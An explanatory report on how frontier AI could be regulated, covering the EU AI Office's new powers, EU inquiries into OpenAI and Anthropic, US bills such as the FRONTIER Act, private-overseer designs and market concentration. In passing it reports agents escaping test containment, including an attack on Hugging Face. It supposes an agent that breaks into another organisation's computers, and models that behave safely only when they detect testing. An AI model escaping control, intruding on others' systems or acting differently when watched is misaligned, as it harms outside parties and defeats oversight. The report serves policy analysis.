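Supervising a company that sells a chatbot built on its own model would be awkward if the AI Office examined the model and 27 countries examined the chatbot. The original Article 75 of the AI Act gave the AI Office powers over applications that a company builds on its own model. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the Office the only authority for these applications under the Act. The rule now also applies when one company makes the model and another in the same group makes the application. It took effect on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

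The Omnibus leaves some applications with national authorities, mainly where a specialist supervisor already exists. These are AI systems in regulated products such as medical devices, in critical infrastructure and in the courts, and some systems that banks, police and border authorities provide.

| Application | Who built it | Who supervises the application under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring program | The model's provider | AI Office |
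| Tutoring program | An independent software company | National authority |
| X-ray tool | The model's provider | National authority |
| Loan-sorting system | A bank, on a model it buys | National financial supervisor |

The AI Office supervises the underlying model in all four cases. Two identical tutoring programs could have different supervisors depending on who made them. National authorities supervise the school that uses the program either way. If a national authority suspects that the provider's own program breaks the rules, it can ask the AI Office to act, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will, and a faulty tutor could do a lot of damage in that time.

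The Omnibus also gave the AI Office responsibility for AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT seems to fall under the Office's responsibility on both grounds, since OpenAI built it on its own models and the Commission has designated it a very large search engine.

For the applications in its charge, the Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal offices. It can make a company's promises binding. It can also compel compliance with daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for a developer with €20 billion in annual sales. Some high-risk applications need an outside assessment before sale, in which case the Commission is responsible for the assessment and the provider pays for it. The EU requires these advance checks for a few applications,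 but not for any models.

The Omnibus provides that the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", without affecting the normal budget procedure. This does not commit the EU to a particular number of staff, although the Office now has considerably more to supervise.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission is already using these powers to respond to the incidents of summer 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, called a meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October. The panel's members include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. On its advice, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

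The Commission sent each company two requests and had their replies by 24 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they affected European companies and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments (KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

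The companies may have a good legal defence. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, as SpringLex's *Article 51* shows. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not apply to models still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

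The official's reading would cover the incidents, but only after containment had failed. A second argument goes further. OpenAI and Anthropic already have duties as providers because they sell models in the EU, and the duty to reduce systemic risk covers risks from a model's development. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The notification rule partly supports this argument, because it applies to models that a company has not finished training. But the rule only requires the company to tell the AI Office about a model, which is a much narrower duty than testing it safely.

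If the companies win, the EU's regulator will have strong powers over released models but weak powers over the stage where advocates of such a regulator say the danger arises. The Commission's broad reading could lead to the first legal battles over the Act, according to Punto Informatico. The inquiries could also cause trouble with Washington, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

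### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company, which avoids the question of when a model comes under the law. Their sample text would apply to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on researching and developing advanced general AI. A developer's duties would be the same before and after a model's release, and could cover unreleased models, the protection of secret methods and checks on new employees.

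They compare this with how differently the United States supervises drugs and banks. A drug does not normally become more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after selling it, so regulators approve drugs one at a time. A bank's mistakes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. Foundation models look more like the bank's products, because developers keep updating them and attackers keep finding new ways to make them misbehave.

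Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to training-compute thresholds such as 10^25 operations. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That same month OpenAI released o1, which gets better answers by using more computing power to answer each question. A small version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Training compute is a weaker guide to what a model can do if developers can improve the model in other ways.

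Training compute is also hard to count. The law has to specify whether repeated work counts when a training run fails and engineers restart it from a saved copy. It also has to specify whether a small model is covered because its design was developed using a large model that is. The EU has settled some of these questions, for instance by counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. But American states might settle them differently, and a company could stop training just below the threshold. A law that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would have a worse flaw, because it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

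Suppose company A spends $5 billion a year on research and trains a small, very capable model with 4 × 10^24 operations. Company B spends $60 million a year and, using cheap chips, trains an ordinary model with 2 × 10^25. The EU would presume that B's model poses systemic risk, but not A's. A law with a $1 billion spending threshold would cover A but not B. Company A is more likely to discover a dangerous new ability, so the spending threshold, which Ball and Ramakrishnan favor, is better for unknown risks. A law that covered only companies exceeding both thresholds would miss A and B.

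Regulating companies has its own difficulties. A developer might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious with so few developers at the frontier. Their definition also counts only spending intended to produce a model that can perform a wide range of tasks about as well as people. Regulators would still have to decide which projects meet that description, so some of the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan want to remove would remain.

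A harder problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheap models. If a company with a $20 million budget can train a model that helps make a biological weapon, a $1 billion threshold would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier, saying only that the leading companies would still need their own rules and that society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

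American proposals have moved partway towards their view. The Obernolte and Trahan draft bill uses revenue to determine which developers it covers. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 combined a threshold of 10^25 operations for models with thresholds for a company's revenue or research spending, according to Quartz (2026).

### What Americans have proposed

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Office. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), Cass Sunstein, a law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, proposes that Congress create a five-member commission. It could investigate developers, demand regular reports, write rules and impose penalties, and it might have to report on the risks of AI within 90 days of its creation.

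Sunstein would like the commission to be independent of the president, but Congress probably cannot guarantee this, since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* largely ended commissioners' protection from dismissal without good cause. The president might instead publicly promise to dismiss members only for good cause. No court could enforce that promise, though breaking it might be embarrassing.

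Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has proposed an agency modelled on nuclear or energy regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a full government department. Their bill of September 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and would require federal approval before later systems were deployed. The Associated Press reported that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. It gave the bill little chance in a Republican Congress.

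*Bern notice*, an opinion piece on the conservative site Blaze Media, draws on a summary from Sanders' office. The department would monitor advanced systems throughout their development, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of prohibited systems. *Bern notice* objects that officials could use these powers to favor well-connected companies or push a political cause, and that one captured federal agency would do more damage than one captured state regulator. The objection has some force because the president can fire a cabinet secretary at will. *Bern notice* also accepts that fifty state systems would cause serious compliance problems.

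In November, according to the magazine *Reason*, Casar called a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. The ban would prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. To enforce it, a regulator would have to know how each company does its research, because examining finished products would not be enough. This is another reason to supervise the company as a whole.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, compares the oversight frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic published in June. Anthropic's would let the government block a dangerous model, as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft, while OpenAI's includes a government evaluator that cannot stop a release.

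By October, Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill with a narrower blocking power. The government could block only models that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Private evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department and paid by the developers, would have 72 hours to report such a risk.

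Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and would forbid any other agency or official to suspend one. A court hearing protects developers from arbitrary orders, and Anthropic has an interest in that protection because the federal government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The bill would also override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

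| Design | Who is in charge | Approval before a model's release | How to stop a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Not required | The Office requests restriction or withdrawal and can fine a provider that refuses |
| Sunstein's commission | Five members, independent if the courts allow it | Undecided | The commission issues an emergency order, probably subject to review by a court |
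| Sanders and Casar's department | A cabinet secretary | Required for advanced systems | The department withholds approval or supervises the system's destruction |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department | Not required | A judge suspends the model at the department's request |

The designs also differ on who should pay. Sunstein tentatively suggests that the law might require AI companies to fund the commission. Anthropic would have developers pay their evaluators a fee that does not depend on the result. The AI Office relies on the EU budget, although it can recover the cost of enforcement from companies that break the rules on applications. Fees would spare taxpayers and give the regulator a steadier income than annual votes in Congress, but an agency that depends on five or ten companies for its salaries may hesitate to close one of them down.

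### The nuclear objection

Opponents of a strong regulator often point to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has licensed American reactors since 1975. Hardly any reactor whose owner applied for a license after that date has started operating; the two newest at the Vogtle plant in Georgia are rare exceptions. Critics attribute this to the commission's incentives, because it would be blamed for an accident at a reactor it approved, while few people would blame it for a plant that was never built.

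The history is less clear than this suggests. Reactor orders had started to collapse before the commission opened, and slower growth in electricity demand, high interest rates and construction costs all contributed. But delay could do more harm in AI than in nuclear power. A reactor may run for decades, so a two-year review uses up a small part of its life. If a model is obsolete after a year, a six-month review uses up half the time its developer has to earn back the cost of training.

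Sunstein cites the nuclear commission as a precedent for his proposed AI commission, but two of his suggestions would make the same result less likely. The AI commission would generally have to weigh a rule's benefits against its costs, and courts could review its rules and penalties. Companies would therefore have grounds to challenge the commission if it considered only accidents and ignored the benefits of AI.

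Cost-benefit analysis is least reliable for the dangers that most concern advocates of a regulator. A $2 billion rule that might prevent a $1 trillion disaster is worth having if it reduces the chance of the disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can currently measure the chance that precisely, so an agency could justify or reject the rule by choosing a different estimate.

Ball and Ramakrishnan can answer that a public regulator need not resemble the nuclear one. They describe options ranging from disclosure to operating licences and constant inspection, and do not commit to any of them. Sanders would not regard slower development as a failure. He told the Associated Press, "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down.'"

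Much of the disagreement is about whether a model should be on the market while the regulator reviews it. If the law requires a licence, the model stays off the market until the agency decides, so a slow agency deprives hospitals and schools of a useful product. Anthropic's draft keeps the model on the market until a judge decides, which leaves the public exposed to a dangerous model if the agency is slow.

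## The case for licensed private overseers under government supervision

A regulator of frontier models has to compete with the developers for engineers who understand the models. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the going rate for these engineers at roughly $1 million a year, far more than Congress lets civil servants earn. Some people therefore want private bodies to do the expert work, while the government licenses those bodies and keeps the power to stop a dangerous model.

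Supporters also expect private bodies to keep up better with the technology. An agency usually has to propose a rule, take comments and defend the result in court, whereas a private assessor can change its tests when a new model makes the old ones useless. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) calls private assessors "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

Both advantages are matters of degree. The federal agency that supervises America's national banks is funded by fees from those banks and sets its own pay scale, so a public body can avoid some of the usual limits. Private rulemaking can also be slow. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may take up to 240 days to decide on a rule proposed by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American brokers. Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give a public agency the same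 freedoms, but doubts that it would.

### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The most detailed proposal of this kind is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It divides developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

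| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risk; register with the Commerce Department; hire an outside auditor every year |
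| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a government licence, for continuing assessment |

Revenue and spending totals cover the previous three years and include affiliates. A company has to pass both limits to move up a tier, so a laboratory that had spent $8 billion on an unreleased model and sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier, with no audit. The government could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with half the computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

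### Audits, assessments and licences

An auditor checks whether a developer followed its own plan, while an IVO judges whether the plan and safeguards are good enough. A developer that promised to test its models once a year for their ability to help make biological weapons, and did so, would pass the audit, but the IVO could still conclude that once a year is not often enough.

The bill treats safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds as in Anthropic's draft bill.

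Read literally, this standard is looser than it sounds, because a model can pass even if a cheap safeguard would halve its danger. For example, a model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits would pass despite a 4% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, since the expected damage is $40 billion. The IVO would also have to estimate the benefits, and its engineers have no special expertise in doing that.

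A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. Applicants would submit a plan describing their tests, their staff's qualifications, how they would prescribe corrections and how they would update their methods. The Under Secretary would have to find that the plan was adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

An IVO would lose its licence if it lost that independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. In the last case, it could keep the licence by showing that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. The threat of losing the licence matters because the bill shields licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries that a victim can prove resulted from wilful misconduct.

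### One developer's year under the bill

Once all the rules are in force, a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual sales renews its registration in January, names its major owners and pays a fee. On 1 March its independent verification organization (IVO) sends a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, as it must at least every six months. The IVO has found that staff do not watch closely enough when AI agents work on the company's own systems, and recommends that a person approve every connection to an outside network.

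The company has until 15 March to tell the IVO what it will do, and the IVO has another week to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By 31 March the company must send the opinion to the Under Secretary with its own account of the findings. It must also publish the IVO's report, but may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details.

In May the company releases a new model with a report on its intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. In June the company loses control of an agent, which breaks into another organisation's computers. The company has 72 hours to report this to the Under Secretary, who can order an extra assessment. If the IVO decides that its March findings no longer hold, it must submit a new report within a week, and the company then has three weeks to send the Under Secretary its response.

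The next regular assessment is due by 1 September. In the autumn an auditor checks whether the company kept to its published plan. Every three months the company also sends the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from its own use of its models.

The company could go this whole year without adopting the recommendation about outside networks, because the bill requires it to answer the IVO but does not expressly require it to follow the IVO's recommendations. The bill leaves the minimum requirements for developers' plans to regulation, and the Under Secretary could perhaps use them to close part of this gap.

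The company could owe up to $1 million per violation per day for breaching its duties, such as by refusing the IVO access. That is about 26 minutes of its sales, but a violation lasting all year could cost $365 million, or almost 2% of its revenue. The US attorney general could sue for these penalties, as could state attorneys general who had opted in to receive the reports.

### Emergency orders

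IVOs could not stop a model themselves. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could also act without a referral and against a developer in any tier. The Secretary could restrict a model's development, release or internal use in these steps:

1. Provisional order. The Secretary makes a preliminary judgement and normally gives the company a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too close. The order lasts up to 45 days.
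2. Hearing. The company has 10 days to ask for one. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. Final order. The Secretary publishes written findings, with sensitive details removed. The order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires new findings.
4. Court. The company can challenge the final order before a federal court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

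Since the Secretary would run the hearing on the Secretary's own order, a company could lose six weeks of sales before a judge considered its case, unless it argued that the law was unconstitutional. Anthropic's draft bill would have a judge consider the case first. In exchange, the FRONTIER Act would make the Secretary's procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

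### How soon it could start

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would then have a year to engage an IVO, starting when the first one with room for a client is licensed. If the bill became law in January 2027 and that licence followed a year later, they would need an IVO by January 2029, and the first assessment might not arrive until the middle of that year.

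Even this may be optimistic. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a December vote was possible. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that the revision would expand independent verification, which the June draft had required of every large developer. It would also let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, so the company in the example could no longer ignore its IVO if officials agreed with its findings.

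The revision would also preserve state laws that protect people better, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July version bars states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations on developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the ban's targets. Illinois is due to require annual independent audits from 2028.

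### A FINRA for frontier AI

Under the FRONTIER Act, several IVOs could compete to check developers, and the government would set the minimum requirements. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO), by contrast, is a single private body that writes binding rules for an industry and enforces them on its members, under a government agency's supervision. FINRA is the best-known example, and Congress has also used SROs for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Thomas proposes an SRO for frontier AI.

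Membership would be compulsory for any company with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations. The supervising agency would update this threshold, because existing members might set it to suit themselves. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote. Companies that run open models would answer directly to the agency.

The board would have two or three more independent governors than industry governors. FINRA's board, for comparison, has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. The members would elect the industry governors, so no company would have its own seat, and a new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. The supervisor could veto a candidate, but only the board could remove a sitting governor.

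Thomas gives this last point great weight because it could make a private board more independent of the White House than a public commission such as Sunstein's. But the board would need its members' cooperation, and a majority of industry governors could block any independent candidate they considered too strict.

If researchers discovered that some models behave safely only when they detect that they are being tested, the supervisor could ask the self-regulatory organisation (SRO) to write a rule on hidden tests within, say, 90 days. The SRO's technical staff would draft it, with help from engineers lent by its members, and the board would vote on it. The rule would take effect only with the supervisor's approval. If the SRO missed the deadline or proposed an inadequate rule, the supervisor could write the rule itself.

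Thomas combines two existing arrangements. The federal energy regulator can order the electric grid's self-regulatory organization (SRO) to propose a rule but has little recourse if the proposal is poor, while the SEC can change FINRA's rules directly. Developers would presumably rather draft a rule with their competitors than wait for an agency to write one, so the threat of agency rules should keep their SRO working. That threat would be weak if the agency had too few experts to write the rules.

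Examiners from the self-regulatory organization (SRO) would check developers' practices and test their models, including those used only internally. A developer could contest a finding within the SRO, then appeal to the board, the supervisor and finally a federal court. The SRO would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, and the supervisor would impose suspensions and large fines.

A levy on companies that sell computing power would pay for all this, with upper and lower limits set by statute. If the SRO hired 300 engineers at $1 million each, a levy of 0.1% on $300 billion of computing sales would cover their pay. Every user of computing power would bear a small share of the cost, so no single developer could threaten to withhold the SRO's income.

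Google adopted the FINRA structure in a June 2026 framework and called its version a FARO. In a personal essay in July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a similar body to be operating by the end of the year. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) reports that Google's proposal would have developers submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but would later become a condition of release in the United States.

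Hassabis also imagined a board that included winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Thomas thinks governors need judgement and political skill more than scientific eminence, because staff would do the technical work.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop another plan, for a body that would report to the SEC. The White House was reviewing the plan in July. Thomas points out that the SEC has unmatched experience with SROs but lacks the expertise and security clearances to evaluate cyber or biological threats. Thomas would instead build the supervisor inside the Commerce Department from part of CAISI, the government's existing centre for testing models.

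### Voluntary schemes

Dean Ball proposed a looser system in 2025, before co-writing the Carnegie paper on regulating companies. The government would license private bodies that set their own safety standards, and a developer could choose to join one. Certification would protect the developer from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. The developer could lose that protection by breaking the body's standards or acting recklessly, and the government could revoke the licence of a body that ignored violations.

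Protecting developers who join a licensed private overseer from lawsuits over misuse of their models would encourage them to join without forcing them, but the protection is worth little to a company that expects to win those lawsuits anyway. It would also leave some victims with nobody to sue except the person who misused the model, who may have no money. If developers could choose among overseers, the overseers might attract members by being lenient. The government would still need some experts of its own to notice this and act on it.

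At the White House in September 2026, developers signed a voluntary pledge on audits. A pledge does not need an act of Congress, and a company that publicly promised audits and then skipped them might face a deception claim from the FTC. But a pledge does not bind developers that don't sign it, and a signatory can publicly withdraw.

### When developers pay the assessors

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer chooses its own IVO and would ordinarily pay it. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded evaluation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid agencies to rate the securities they issued. An agency that gave honest but unwelcome ratings risked losing business to a more generous one. The incentive to please clients could be stronger for IVOs, since few developers would be large enough to need one. A firm that earned half its income from one client would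 hesitate to recommend that the client delay a product.

The bill partly addresses this. A developer and its annual auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. These provisions don't stop a developer from replacing a strict firm with a more lenient one the following year.

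Germer (2026) raises a related concern in the accounting press. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that it lacks truly independent verification and records that companies make as events happen. Without such records, an assessor who arrives months later has to rely on the developer's recollection of why it released a model.

Nguyen and colleagues would fund the standards only with neutral, non-industry money and have developers pay for shared testing tools. Public-interest institutions such as RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, would do the evaluations. Developers would commit funding and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Thomas's levy has the same purpose. Congress could also keep the IVO system and let the Under Secretary assign IVOs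 to developers, which would remove the IVOs' incentive to be lenient without requiring a new source of money.

### Too few assessors

Most people who can test a frontier model properly work for the developers. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, argues that a shortage of licensed assessors could keep competitors out as effectively as a ban. This objection is weak against the current IVO requirement, which applies only after a company has spent $10 billion on AI. It is stronger against the annual audits, which start at $1 billion and also require auditors with experience in frontier safety.

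The shortage could also hurt the largest companies. The bill's one-year deadline starts for all of them when the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO that can take a client. If five developers needed an IVO and the only licensed firm could serve two, the other three would break the law through no fault of their own. Congress could avoid this by starting the deadline only when licensed IVOs had enough capacity to serve all the developers.

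To guard against a shortage, the bill would let IVOs subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, though the IVOs would remain responsible for the whole. It would also have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity, barriers to entry and their independence from the industry. Nguyen and colleagues also propose funding scholarships and stable careers for evaluators, and restricting their moves to frontier companies.

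The need for security clearances makes the shortage worse, because tests of a model's ability to help with weapons can involve classified information. Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer thinks outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His bill would have the National Security Agency evaluate models for 30 days before release, extendable by another 30.

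Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a small group of intelligence officials with security clearances use secret threat information to help private evaluators improve their tests, but not write the tests. They also warn that the science of assessing frontier models is not yet settled, so hiring more assessors would not by itself make the results reliable. They propose certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single set of test results.

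### Public power in private hands

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts do not let private bodies exercise government power alone. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind the horse racing self-regulatory organization (SRO) because the FTC, which supervised the SRO, could reject its rules but not rewrite them. About six weeks later, Congress gave the FTC the power to rewrite them. In 2024 another appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm until the SEC had reviewed the case.

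Thomas's design accounts for these limits by requiring the supervisor to approve every rule and allowing it to edit and enforce the rules itself. But each of these powers reduces the speed and independence that were the reason for using a private body. A rule on hidden tests would have to wait for an official whom the president can dismiss, and that official could rewrite it for political reasons. Thomas would limit edits to subjects in the statute, require the supervisor to give reasons, and let courts settle disputes, but these safeguards would also take time.

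The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids the constitutional problem because IVOs only give opinions, while the Secretary issues emergency orders and government lawyers seek penalties. Trahan's revision would likewise give federal officials, rather than IVOs, the power to order corrections. Those officials would need enough expertise to judge whether a recommendation was sound, especially when a developer's engineers disputed it.

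## Is the market for foundation models concentrated, and will it stay so?

Utility-style rules are most useful when customers have few suppliers and little prospect of getting more. Foundation models in 2026 fit only part of that description. A few companies make the best models, but those models are close in quality, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, follow within months. It is less clear whether so many developers can keep paying for new models.

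### Forces that favour a few suppliers

High training costs favour the developer with the most customers, because it can spread those costs most widely. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. Such estimates usually leave out trial runs before the final training run. Korinek and Vipra also cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier systems roughly tripled each year over 15 years.

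Rising training costs can reduce the number of developers a market can support. Suppose customers pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to answer their requests, and each developer must spend $10 billion a year on training. Six developers can break even if they share the market equally. If training costs triple every year while the $60 billion doubles, there is room for four developers after one year and two after two years. If both triple, there is still room for six. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether training costs or the amount available to cover them will grow faster. They suspect that rising costs helped push the start-ups Inflection, Adept and Character.ai into their 2024 deals with larger companies.

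One model can check computer code, plan a holiday and give health advice. Economists call the saving from serving several markets with the same product an economy of scope. A company that trained a frontier model only for hospitals would pay most of what OpenAI pays for training but have a small fraction of its customers.

Chips and engineers are scarce. Korinek and Vipra quote a bank's estimate that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. Engineers prefer to work where there is plenty of computing power, so a newcomer has to outbid established companies for both chips and engineers. However, xAI's quick rise shows that a newcomer with enough money can do this.

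Customers also tend to stay with the models they already use. Using data from Microsoft's cloud, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the share of business customers using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But most of those customers gave more than 90% of their work to a single model, which suggests that they were trying out the others. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) similarly reports that old versions of open-weight models remain in use alongside newer ones. Neither finding proves that customers would find it hard to switch, since a business may keep a model because it works well.

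The last force, the use of a good model to help build the next one, has no close equivalent in older industries. Suppose a new generation takes 12 months to develop without AI help, 11 months with a competitor's tools and nine with the leader's. The leader gains two months on its competitor with every generation, even if it wins no new customers. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. It would weaken if each improvement were much harder to find than the one before.

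### Forces that favour competition

Social networks became concentrated partly because people join the one their friends use. This network effect is weak for foundation models, because a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up. Like Goldstein and Salib, Korinek and Vipra do not think user data is the main source of model improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that companies that are behind can benefit more from extra data than the leaders if each additional piece is worth much less than the one before.

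Open-weight models reduce the power of the leading developers by giving customers an alternative and by letting companies other than the developer run the model. Demirer and colleagues counted 14 open-weight models that were each available from at least ten companies in late 2025. If one of those companies raised its price, a customer could get the same model from another. Most closed models were available from only one company.

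Open-weight models probably limit some prices more than others. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes a theoretical model in which customers with simple needs switch to a cheap open alternative, customers with demanding needs stay with the best closed model, and the closed developer responds by cutting prices for those in between. A school that wants help with routine letters would then benefit more from competition than a hospital that needs the best available model.

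A growing market also helps small developers. Korinek and Vipra put all spending on generative AI in 2023 at about $3 billion. By August 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue alone was above $65 billion, according to the SemiAnalysis article *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026). Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a full year, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the second is more than twenty times the first. A developer with 5% of a market that size could pay for training runs that the market leader could not have afforded in 2023.

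### Why Korinek and Vipra changed their view

In a memo leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had lasting protection from open models, because small models trained on the answers of large ones seemed almost as good. Vipra and Korinek took the opposite view that September, describing a natural monopoly. They cited later research showing that these imitations handled general questions well but lacked the larger models' breadth and depth.

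By November 2024 the strongest models were much closer to one another. Korinek and Vipra measured the gap with a public leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers to the same request. Each model has a score, and the chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

where Δ is A's score minus B's. OpenAI's best model scored 1,340 and Anthropic's 1,286. With a difference of 54 points, people would prefer OpenAI's answer 57.7% of the time, which is not much better than a coin toss. The original GPT-4 scored 1,186, so OpenAI's new model would have beaten it about 71% of the time. OpenAI had improved a great deal in 20 months, but its competitors had improved almost as much.

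When products are this similar, sellers undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer, which economists call Bertrand competition. Customers benefit, but sellers have little money left for the next training run. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra compared the situation to the early years of online platforms, when companies lost money for years because each hoped to be the one that survived. Eventually most gave up, and the survivors could charge much more. Economists say that a market "tips" when it goes from several competitors to one or two dominant companies in this way. Korinek and Vipra treated monopoly as a possible outcome, not as the state of the market at the time.

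### Counting sellers or counting models

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and a market with four equal sellers scores 2,500. Since 2023, US merger guidelines have treated markets above 1,800 points as highly concentrated.

Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI received 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, mainly through ChatGPT, while Microsoft received 30% and Google 7%. Because Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, the concentration index can be calculated with the two companies counted separately or together.

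| Method | Calculation | Points from OpenAI and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as two sellers | 39² + 30² | 2,421 |
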